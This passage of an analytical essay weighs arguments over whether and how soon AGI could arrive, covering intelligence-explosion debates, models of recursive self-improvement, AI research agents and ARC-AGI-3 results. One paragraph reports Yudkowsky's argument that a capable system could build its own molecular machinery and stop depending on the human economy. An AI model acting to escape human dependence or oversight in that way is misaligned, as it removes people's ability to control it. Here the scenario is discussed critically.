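Landgrebe and Smith also argue that much human skill is practical and unconscious, so nobody could ever supply the data to train a machine in it. But children learn to ride a bicycle by trial and error, without being given such data, and a robot can likewise generate its own data by practising.

### What test results can settle

Many people would object that AI systems now do well on tests. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the tests are unreliable. They cite, among other things, an OpenAI audit that found faulty problems in a popular coding benchmark, and evidence that models had seen some test questions in training. But they concede that this doesn't support their own thesis, because an unreliable test can't show whether a machine has an ability. They also accept that models still show measurable, if more modest, performance on tests designed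 to keep the answers out of the training data.

They predict that machines will fail on constantly renewed material, being unable to cope with sequences of text that were absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is already false, because most long messages people type to a language model are sequences nobody has written before, and the model usually answers sensibly.

They could reply that such messages are new only in their wording and mostly follow familiar patterns. A more relevant test would have a system run a small business for a year, while customers, suppliers and laws change, and compare its results with those of human managers.

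## Limits on what greater intelligence could achieve

Landgrebe and Smith think that complex systems will keep machines below human level. A more modest argument is that machines may reach human level, but any further intelligence would achieve little because of obstacles in the outside world. People face the same obstacles, so this argument can't show that AGI is impossible. It is relevant to what a machine far above human level could do, and it may be relevant to when AGI arrives, because some forecasters expect AI systems to speed up AI research.

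Even a definite limit on what intelligence can achieve may be very high. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and wrote its reply to Chollet, warns against reasoning that something is "bounded, therefore harmless". The heat of a supernova, for example, is finite, but a fireproof suit would not protect anyone from it.

### Chaos

A system is chaotic if small errors in measuring its present state grow exponentially. Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every day, and that the forecast becomes useless once it is off by 4 degrees. Then

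days of useful forecast = log₂(4 ÷ initial error in degrees)

If the error in a forecast doubles every day, an initial error of an eighth of a degree reaches 4 degrees after five days. Measurements a thousand times finer would extend the forecast by only about ten days, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and measurements a million times finer would extend it by about twenty. A more intelligent forecaster could make better use of the same measurements, but could not recover details that nobody measured.

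Many useful predictions don't run into this limit. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, because errors in the positions of the planets grow very slowly. People can often steer a system they can't predict, as a thermostat controls a room's temperature without forecasting the weather. Chaos can even help with steering, because small pushes have large effects. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small, well-timed adjustments can hold some chaotic systems on a regular path.

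### Calculations without shortcuts

Some processes may have no shortcut, so that the only way to find out what happens after a million steps is to work through a million steps. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility. His best-known example, Rule 30, starts with one black cell in an endless row of white ones and computes each new row from the last. A cell turns black if exactly one of these statements is true of the previous row:

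- Its left neighbour was black.
- The cell itself or its right neighbour was black, or both were.

The colours down the middle of the resulting pattern look random. The only known way to find the millionth colour is to compute roughly all the rows before it, though nobody has proved that there is no quicker way.

A machine that has to work through every step can still finish much faster than a person. Many questions also don't depend on the exact outcome. For example, about half the cells in the center column of Rule 30 are black, as far as anyone has checked. Similarly, an engineer designing a wing needs to know its average lift, not the path of every eddy.

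Programs can also find good approximate answers to intractable problems. One such problem is finding the shortest round trip through a set of towns. With only 20 towns there are about 60 million billion possible trips, and no known algorithm finds the shortest one quickly for every large map. But a program can start with any trip and look for two legs that cross. Uncrossing them always shortens the trip on a flat map, so the program repeats this until no crossings are left. With more elaborate swaps of the same kind, programs usually get within a few percent of the shortest trip. This works because good trips mostly connect neighbouring towns, so the program can improve one region without making the others worse. On a map designed to defeat this method, the program could get stuck with a much longer trip.

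If a delivery company's routes are 3% longer than the shortest possible ones, no amount of intelligence could shorten them by more than 3%. But nobody knows how far today's medicines or batteries are from the best possible ones, so a limit close to human performance in one field is weak evidence about the limits in others.

### Waiting for the world

Experiments and construction take time however clever the planner is. Suppose a new drug takes ten years: two to design it, and eight to test it, get it approved and build the factory. If a machine could design it instantly, the drug would still take eight years. The general rule, known as Amdahl's law, is

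overall speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

where *p* is the share of the time spent on the part that gets faster, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. With *p* = 0.2, the overall speedup can never exceed 1.25. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company has run into this law itself. Claude writes code so quickly that human review of the code has become the constraint.

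The drug example leaves out the value of choosing better experiments. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If a better planner chose drugs that succeeded half the time, the same number of trials would produce five times as many new drugs, even if each drug still took eight years.

Builders also need other people's consent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by The Economist that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But consent is a less rigid limit than the others, because people can change their minds and governments can overrule them.

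Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently capable system might bypass many of these limits. If it could design proteins to order, he argues, it could build its own molecular machinery and stop depending on most of the human economy. Biochemists already use AI to design some proteins, but nobody has turned this into a general manufacturing method, and such a system would presumably still have to test its designs.

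### Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The philosopher Thorstad lists David Chalmers, Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell among those who have since defended similar ideas. Chollet rejected the idea in his 2017 essay. Apart from the no-free-lunch theorem, his argument was roughly this:

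1. Intelligence develops only in a suitable body, environment and culture, so nobody can raise it indefinitely by improving the brain alone.
2. People with exceptional brains don't gain exceptional power over the world.
3. No individual can build an AI more intelligent than people. It takes a civilisation, with its books, tools and billions of brains, and the same will be true of AIs that try to build better AIs.
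4. Systems that improve themselves run into bottlenecks and diminishing returns. Science, for example, advances at a steady pace even though it keeps producing better tools for scientists.
5. So AI will improve gradually, as part of civilisation, and there will be no explosion.

Chollet is right that environment matters. He pointed out that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) similarly distinguishes an individual's cognitive capacity from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems that includes the use of technology. But an AI system can start with the books and software that civilisation has already produced. Yudkowsky also objects that a system may need some experience without needing a lot. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero took three days to teach itself to play Go far better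 than any person, without studying human games. However, a computer can play millions of games of Go against itself, whereas a system that learns to run clinical trials has to wait for patients.

The point about exceptional people is weak because, as Yudkowsky replies, all human brains have nearly the same design and size, so we can't infer from the differences between people what a very different mind could do. No chimpanzee has built a rocket, but it would have been wrong to conclude that no human could reach the moon.

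Yudkowsky also argues that one system could outdo a civilisation. He cites AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed centuries of human work on Go, and Garry Kasparov, who won a game of chess against thousands of people choosing their moves together online. Kasparov's win suggests that human brains don't combine very efficiently. But chess and Go are unusually self-contained. AI research also needs chips, data and experiments, which a system can't obtain just by thinking.

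Chollet's case is strongest on diminishing returns. Yudkowsky broadly accepts that science hasn't sped up recently, but he blames human institutions and the need for every newborn to learn everything from scratch, whereas software can be copied. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that steady progress in industries from farming to semiconductors has required an ever-growing research effort. This supports Chollet, but the need for more research would not prevent an intelligence explosion if AI systems did the additional work.

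Chollet went further and claimed that self-improving systems can't achieve exponential progress in practice. Yudkowsky replied that the world economy has grown exponentially. This refutes the general claim, but the economy grew partly because it had more people and natural resources, so it doesn't show what a self-improving system could do without them. Exponential growth can also be slow. A blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest. The balance grows exponentially but takes about 70 years to double.

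### When gains compound and when they fade

A simple model shows what the dispute depends on. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI algorithms, so that doubling *A* halves the computing power needed to train a system of a given ability. Assume that the number of human researchers and chips stays the same, and that

improvement in *A* per year = *c* × *A*ʳ

where *c* is a constant and *r* measures the strength of the feedback. When *A* rises by 1%, the yearly improvement rises by about *r* percent. If *A* starts at 100 and initially grows by 10% a year, its growth rate changes as follows:

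| Feedback | Growth rate at *A* = 100 | At *A* = 200 | At *A* = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.5 | 10% | 7.1% | 5% |
| *r* = 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| *r* = 1.5 | 10% | 14.1% | 20% |

If *r* is below 1, progress continues but growth fades. If *r* is above 1, growth accelerates without more people or chips, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. With *r* = 1.5, *A* would become infinite after 20 years, so *r* would have to fall before then.

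In their basic model, *r* has two parts. Better algorithms directly make it easier or harder to find further ones, and they also make AI systems more capable, which helps with the research. So

*r* = direct effect + (gain in capability from better algorithms × gain in research from more capable AI)

Suppose the direct effect is 0.4, a 1% gain in efficiency makes AI 2% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up research by 0.2%. Then *r* = 0.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.8, and growth fades. If AI becomes twice as useful to researchers, *r* rises to 0.4 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.2, and growth accelerates. Good's argument leaves out this condition. Even if machines did all AI research without human help, progress could still slow if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than the machines' ability to find them.

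Acceleration may also be temporary. If training a system requires 50 days of one process and 50 of another, and AI speeds up only one of them, the total can't fall below 50 days. Some improvements have a low limit. For example, code that uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

The speed of progress alone doesn't show whether *r* is above 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar model to show that more productive research can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying. A system may also be self-amplifying before anyone notices an acceleration.

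### Has the acceleration begun?

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many AI benchmarks into one score. In their calculation, growth accelerates if

return to research × gain in research per ECI point × ECI points per gain in efficiency > 1

They took the return to research to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year. From past models they estimated that the ECI score rises by about 6.5 points each time efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7. So each additional point would have to increase research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

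The actual gain seems to be smaller than 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or about 9%. A gain of 15% per point would have raised productivity more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but that it seems to be getting stronger and could cross the threshold soon.

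This conclusion is sensitive to the estimates behind it. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4% per point. But one estimate they list puts the growth in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If everything else stayed the same, that would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, below their estimate of 9%. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold again. The calculation also leaves out a slower feedback loop, in which companies use the extra revenue from better AI to buy more chips.

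### What AI companies report about themselves

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company judged by its own metrics that it had met this goal (Fortune, 2026). It reported 3.1 days of agent work for each day of human work, but eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

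Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, also from 2026, reports that the share of results AI systems could reproduce in a benchmark of published studies rose from about 20% to nearly all within fifteen months. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the company also found that its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024, and that an unreleased version of Claude made better research decisions than people 64% of the time. These figures are self-reported too, and the number of lines is a poor measure of how much the code advances research.

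Outside the companies, agents have done less well at improving programs that experts have already improved many times. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and 82 improvements have made training 33 times faster. The Decoder reports that METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record, and the models made only small contributions. For comparison, METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each one-percent speedup. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to robots that pick the low-hanging apples. The robots save a lot of work at first but contribute less once only the high apples are left.

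### Can agents do open-ended research?

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on a harder kind of task, with no score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect distribution shift in models that analyse tables. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed what the agents had written.

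The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed faults in rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments, although people had to repair one bug in the software that ran them. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with reasonable ideas, much like the human authors' own. They then abandoned them after weak tests on small or hand-picked data sets, and one concluded from a few failed attempts that no method of the kind it was looking for could work. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the human reviewers, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis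 and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, most of the same problems appeared.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But they released their materials for one of the papers so that others can check their judgement, and both reviewers were confident that the work was poor.

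If AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could use them to train agents to produce it. The AI reviewers in the experiment were right to criticise the two papers, but both papers were bad, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that progress in AI may not depend on research of this kind. If progress comes mostly from improving measurable scores, agents with poor judgement could still speed it up a great deal. If it depends on choosing good questions and knowing when to give up on an idea, human researchers will remain the bottleneck until agents learn to do both.

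## The argument that current learning methods are the limit

Many researchers who doubt that AGI is near still think it is possible, but expect today's learning methods to fall short. Yann LeCun told James Manyika of Google, in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), that he has no doubt machines will one day be as intelligent as people in every domain. But he thinks this will take "a few conceptual breakthroughs", and that language models will not get there however large they become. If he is right, a better method could overcome the limits of current ones, as happened with the single artificial neuron.

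### LeCun on predicting the world

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text. This is feasible because the vocabulary is finite, so the model can give each possible word a probability, even if there are 50,000 of them. LeCun spent at least ten years trying something similar with video, hoping that a system that could predict what happens next would learn how the physical world works. Video turned out to be much harder to predict. Even a tiny picture of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours has 16⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible versions, far too many to give each one a probability. Much of the detail is also unpredictable, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree.

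LeCun therefore wants machines to predict only what they can. In his design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a network called the encoder, *E*, turns each picture into a simpler description, and a second network, *P*, predicts the description of a later picture. In simplified form, training reduces

‖*P*(*E*(now)) − *E*(later)‖²

which is the squared distance between the predicted description and the real one. For a car at a junction, a good description would include its position and speed but leave out the leaves behind it. One danger is that the encoder may learn to describe every picture identically. The error is then zero, but the system has learned nothing, so the training method has to prevent this.

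If such a system also takes actions into account, it has a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. It can then try out plans in the model before acting. LeCun argues that a pure language model can't do this, because it writes one word after another without searching for the best answer. He accepts that systems which generate many answers and pick the best one do search, but calls their method "very primitive". He adds that companies improve their models by training them on experts' answers, and that there will always be questions this training doesn't cover.

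The huge number of possible videos is weaker evidence against predicting video than it seems. A 1,000-word text has 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, also too many to list, but language models cope by predicting one word at a time. A video model could likewise predict one small patch at a time. LeCun replies that people have tried this and it doesn't work very well, but better experiments could overturn that result.

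LeCun's argument is stronger when applied to robots. At Davos in January 2026, he said that language models had succeeded "because language is easy", and that there were still no domestic robots (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). His own approach has made some progress in robotics. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025 while he worked there, learned from more than a million hours of video. After training on another 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan simple movements for robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data. That is still a long way from a robot that can do housework. LeCun now runs a company that builds world models, so he has a commercial stake in the argument, as do the people who sell language models.

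### Marcus on generalisation

In the 1990s the psychologist Gary Marcus trained a simple neural network to copy binary numbers. He trained it only on even numbers, which end in 0. When he gave it 1111, it output 1110. Each output digit had its own weights, and the last digit had been 0 in every training example. People who see the same examples usually conclude that the output is the same as the input.

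Marcus argued in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that networks of this kind generalise well between their training cases but badly beyond them. He thinks machines need symbols that can stand for anything, like the *x* in algebra, and he has long recommended combining neural networks with symbolic AI.

Today's language models copy odd numbers without trouble because a transformer can copy any symbol from one place to another, so this failure belonged to an older design. Marcus's recommendation has held up better. Language models now often write and run programs or check their proofs with Lean, and he argued in 2025 that such tools vindicate the hybrid approach. He has a point, though a neural network still generates the programs and proofs, and it learned to do so from examples.

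### A survey of researchers

Sceptics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. More than 60% thought that a system with anything like human reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic. The survey had 475 participants, two thirds of them academics. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* reports that Stuart Russell, who contributed to the accompanying report, said that investing so much in scaling without trying to understand the results had always seemed "misplaced" to him.

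The 76% may be a percentage of far fewer than 475 people, because participants chose which topics to answer questions about. AAAI (2025) reports that only 31% answered the questions for its chapter on AI systems with bodies, and warns of the resulting bias. The share was 36% for another chapter, *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If a similar share answered the questions about AGI, the 76% is a percentage of about 150 to 170 people who were interested enough in the topic to choose it.

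The result also doesn't show when respondents expect AGI. Someone who thinks AGI needs one new idea, and expects that idea next year, would have given the same answer as someone who expects to wait a century. The answers date from spring 2025 at the latest, when models that reason at length before answering were still new. Few of the panel's doubts concern limits in principle. For example, the chapter on AI with bodies finds "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to human-level performance.

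### The argument from learning speed

One sceptic argued in late 2025 that the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 was below one in a thousand. The argument has five premises:

1. AI systems need far more practice than people to learn the same skill.
2. They stop learning when their training ends.
3. They do badly on cases that differ much from their training data.
4. For most human skills, there isn't enough data to train them.
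5. Building ever larger systems can't make up for this, because the cost rises too fast.

The main example for the first premise is AlphaStar, a Google DeepMind program that reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II in 2019. By this account, it needed 60,000 years of play against itself. Even a human professional who reached that level at 35 after playing 16 hours a day since birth would have practiced for about 23 years (35 × 16/24), so the machine needed more than 2,500 times as much practice.

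AlphaStar's training time is uncertain, however. Sublime (2024), who also considers neural networks a poor basis for AGI, puts it at only 200 years in *The AI Race*, about nine times the human figure. DeepMind announced that number in January 2019 for each agent in an early version. The 60,000 years may refer to the later version, or to all the agents that trained against one another. A professional might more realistically have played six hours a day for ten years, or 2.5 years of practice in total. AlphaStar would then have needed either 80 or 24,000 times as much. It learned much more slowly than people by any of these estimates, but the exact factor is unreliable.

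The comparison also leaves out what people know before they start. A new player can already recognise objects, knows roughly how armies and supplies work, and can ask a friend for advice. AlphaStar started with none of this, although it imitated recorded human games before it played against itself.

Some of the human advantage comes from evolution, which probably supplied a good inductive bias rather than detailed knowledge. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, or 750 megabytes, and only part of that concerns the brain. Engineers still have to find a substitute for this inductive bias.

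A fairer test would give the machine a general education first and then count how much practice it needs to learn something new. Language models get such an education, though a very inefficient one. Meta's Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and a person reading eight hours a day would need more than 3,000 lifetimes to read that much. But a company only has to give the model this education once, and after that the relevant measure is how quickly the model learns each new task.

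### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks are meant to measure this. In ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Language models that answered immediately did badly even as they grew. From late 2024, models that reason step by step before answering did much better. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with harder puzzles of the same type, and the best competition entry that year scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in 2026 and that the winner reached 91.25%.

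The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmarks, suspects that part of this progress comes from training on similar puzzles, which a company can generate by the millions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the colours by ARC's number code, although the testers had not mentioned it.

ARC-AGI-3 is the foundation's attempt to make this harder. It consists of small video games without instructions. The player sees a grid, presses keys or clicks on cells, and has to find out how the game works and how to win. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar objects. Most are private, and the designers deliberately made these different from the public ones.

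The score depends on how many actions the player takes:

score for a level = (actions a good human player needed ÷ actions the AI needed)²

Later levels count more. Suppose a game has five levels with weights from 1 to 5, and a model completes only the first three. It uses as many actions as the human player on the first level and twice as many on the other two, so its level scores are 1, 1/4 and 1/4. Its game score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/4)/15, or 15%.

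A model with some ability can therefore still get a low score. One that finished every level with four times as many actions as the human player would score only about 6%. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games does not mean that a typical person would finish them all. It tested each game on ten members of the public and kept the game if at least two of them completed it.

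### Why one model has two scores

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.37% according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, and 0.50% in the foundation's revised April figures. Scores then rose quickly. The table combines figures from the foundation, The Decoder and Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

| Model | Standard set-up | Set-up with more memory |
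|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write after each move. The second set-up, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses the older parts of the record when it gets too long. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* put Astra's costs at $26,000 in the first set-up and $19,000 in the second, which also produced the better result.

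Memory seems to matter more here than reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the second set-up with its reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points higher than its score in the standard set-up at maximum effort.

TNW also points out that many people, including its own reporters, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores come from different set-ups. In the same set-up, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. Sol's 38.3% comes from OpenAI's own test. OpenAI titled its post *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), but 38.3% is nearly five times 7.8%, so the two scores may come from different sets of games.

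The second set-up raises a question of fairness, and the foundation had good reasons to be wary of extra software. In an earlier trial, Claude Opus 4.6 used software written by people who had studied some of the games, and it scored 97.1% on one game but 0% on another. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet considers settings fair if their designers did not develop them for the benchmark and every customer can use them. By that standard, 99.9% is the better guide to what a customer's system could do, while 62.7% is better for comparing models.

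### Has Astra learned to learn?

Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation called this "effectively reaching human parity" in a statement for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The first premise is out of date in its broad form, because at least one AI system can learn an unfamiliar game from about as little experience as a person needs.

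The result has limits. The score doesn't count the computing the model does between moves, and the 55 games cost $26,000, or about $470 each, whereas people rarely need more than 20 minutes to finish one. The games are also turn-based and have no random details like moving leaves. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote down the rules of each game in a compact symbolic shorthand, which looks a lot like a world model. This is evidence against LeCun's view that language models can't build a world model, but not against his view that they can't build one from video.

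The games may also not have been entirely new to the latest models. The format had been public since March, so companies could have trained their models on similar games. Results on Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games, suggest that this may have happened with Claude Opus 5. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, the model improved much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game before its first move, but did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. The creator of Witness thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though the test can't show what data Anthropic used.

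So the third premise, weak generalisation, still has some support. It had much more in 2019, when AlphaStar could not play on maps it had not trained on. Sublime notes that even very weak human players can easily play on unfamiliar maps.

### Mathematics and new ideas

The sceptic claimed in late 2025 that no language model had ever produced a correct new idea in any academic field. This was already doubtful. In May 2025 Google DeepMind had presented AlphaEvolve, a system built on language models. It found a way to multiply certain 4-by-4 matrices with 48 multiplications instead of the 49 needed by the previous best method, from 1969.

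Models have since improved greatly at mathematics. Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath benchmark, consists of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed 98% for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, measured 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. It had corrected the benchmark because 42% of all FrontierMath problems contained errors.

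These problems already had known answers, so open problems are a better test of new ideas. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, many of them still open. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them, but the model had only found published solutions that the keeper of the list of Erdős problems didn't know about. In January 2026 Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, judged that AI had solved one of the problems more or less on its own. When GPT-5.6 came out, Alberto mentioned the refutation of an Erdős conjecture as something readers already knew about.

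OpenAI also says that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. According to the conjecture, if a road network stays connected whichever single road is closed, there is a set of round trips that together use every road exactly twice. In October 2026 the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, The Next Web reported. Many come with proofs in Lean, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Even with a Lean proof, people still have to check whether the formal statement matches the manuscript's title. The manuscripts are best treated as claims until outside mathematicians have checked them.

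The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities verified in November 2026 is stronger evidence. Alpöge worked on it with Claude, so it doesn't show what the model could have done alone, but it makes it very hard to defend the claim that language models contribute nothing new.

Demis Hassabis has a more careful version of the doubt. Kahn reports that he said at Davos that coming up with an important conjecture is "much harder" than solving one. People posed the Riemann Hypothesis and the Erdős problems. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested also failed mainly at choosing and pursuing research ideas.

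### Learning after training

The second premise has held up best. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after its release, and continuing to train it on new data would risk damaging what it has already learned. For example, the program that estimates flat prices learned a price of 5,000 euros per square metre in one city. If it then trains only on sales in a second city, where the price is 3,000, its single weight moves from 5 to 3, and it values a flat of 70 square metres in the first city at 210,000 euros instead of 350,000. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A large network can store the prices for both cities, but ordinary training does nothing to protect what it learned earlier.

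Developers get around the problem by letting models keep notes and long records, as in the second ARC-AGI-3 set-up. This works well for a game that takes minutes, but a job can involve more text than a model can keep in view. If an employee reads and hears 50,000 words a day, a model with room for 750,000 words would have to start summarising or discarding what it has seen after 15 working days. A good summary may be enough for many jobs, but skills that people acquire through long practice are hard to write down.

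Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini programme, said in 2026 that he would probably have called today's models AGI seven years earlier, but that they still can't learn from experience, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. Hassabis listed continual learning and better long-term memory among the abilities that models still lack.

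### Scarce data and rising costs

The fourth premise is true of some fields. Therapists, for example, rarely record their sessions, and important business negotiations happen in private. In April 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation made the point more precisely, writing that reasoning models can automate a field if they have enough knowledge of it and get exact feedback on whether their answers are correct. Mathematics and programming meet both conditions, but therapy meets neither very well, since records are scarce and it may take months to find out whether treatment helped.

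This argument would explain why models improved so fast at mathematics and why they can still be poor at research that has no score. If it is right, progress in other fields will depend on how much models can carry over from problems whose answers can be checked. The ARC-AGI-3 games are weak evidence on this point, because a program can easily tell whether a player has won.

To support the fifth premise, sceptics cite a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord about reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries out answers and learns from the successful ones. Ord calculated that scaling this stage up by as much again as companies already have would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. This is a good argument against simply repeating that scale-up.

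But training methods change, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about threefold a year. At that rate, in under 13 years developers could do with today's computing power what would now take a million times as much. That would be too slow for AGI by 2032 if AGI needed such an increase. However, the standard ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months without a manyfold increase in the world's electricity supply, so companies evidently still have ways to improve their models that don't require one.

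### Would a new method take long?

Even if current methods are not enough, AGI may be close. Hassabis said in January 2026 that it might need "one or two more breakthroughs", but he gave it a 50% chance of arriving within the decade. A few months later, he thought it possible within five years. In September 2026, LeCun still called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the French magazine Alliancy.

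The two sides also disagree about what counts as a language model. LeCun says that models which generate many answers and choose among them are "no longer pure LLMs". The foundation reports that language models without step-by-step reasoning still do poorly on ARC-AGI-1, so the people who said in 2023 that scale alone would not solve such puzzles were right. But by the end of 2024 companies had a method that worked, built on the same language models. Progress on prediction from video has been much slower. LeCun has worked on it for well over a decade and still considers it unsolved.

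## Promises and disappointments from 1956 to the 1990s

Critics of language models can point out that AI researchers have overestimated their favourite method several times, but later writers have exaggerated parts of that record. Muehlhauser (2016) studied old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and read many of the famous ones in their original context. He found that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973, but some of the best-known quotations are misleading or disputed.

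### The founders' forecasts

Most of the early forecasts that people still quote came from three pioneers: Herbert Simon, who had helped to write Logic Theorist; I. J. Good, the mathematician who described the intelligence explosion; and Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
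| Simon | 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion | by 1967 |
| Good | 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | about 1979 |
| Simon | 1960 | Machines will be able to do any human work | by 1980 |
| Good | 1962 | A machine that can design better machines | 1978 |
| Minsky | 1967 | The problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" | within a generation |
| Good | 1970 | A machine far better than people at all intellectual work | about 1994 |

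Simon's chess forecast came true thirty years late, when Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

Simon's 1960 forecast, that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", is harder to interpret. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level machines, because in the same passage he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. But comparative advantage concerns who should do a job, not who can do it. Suppose a machine types ten times as fast as a person and digs twice as fast. If there are too few machines to do everything, they should type and people should dig, even though the machines dig faster. Simon could therefore expect people to go on digging and still mean his forecast literally. Another of his remarks from 1960 supports the literal reading. He wrote that in much less than 25 years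 there would be "the technical capability of substituting machines for any and all human functions in organizations", a remark the historian Thomas Haigh quotes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM.

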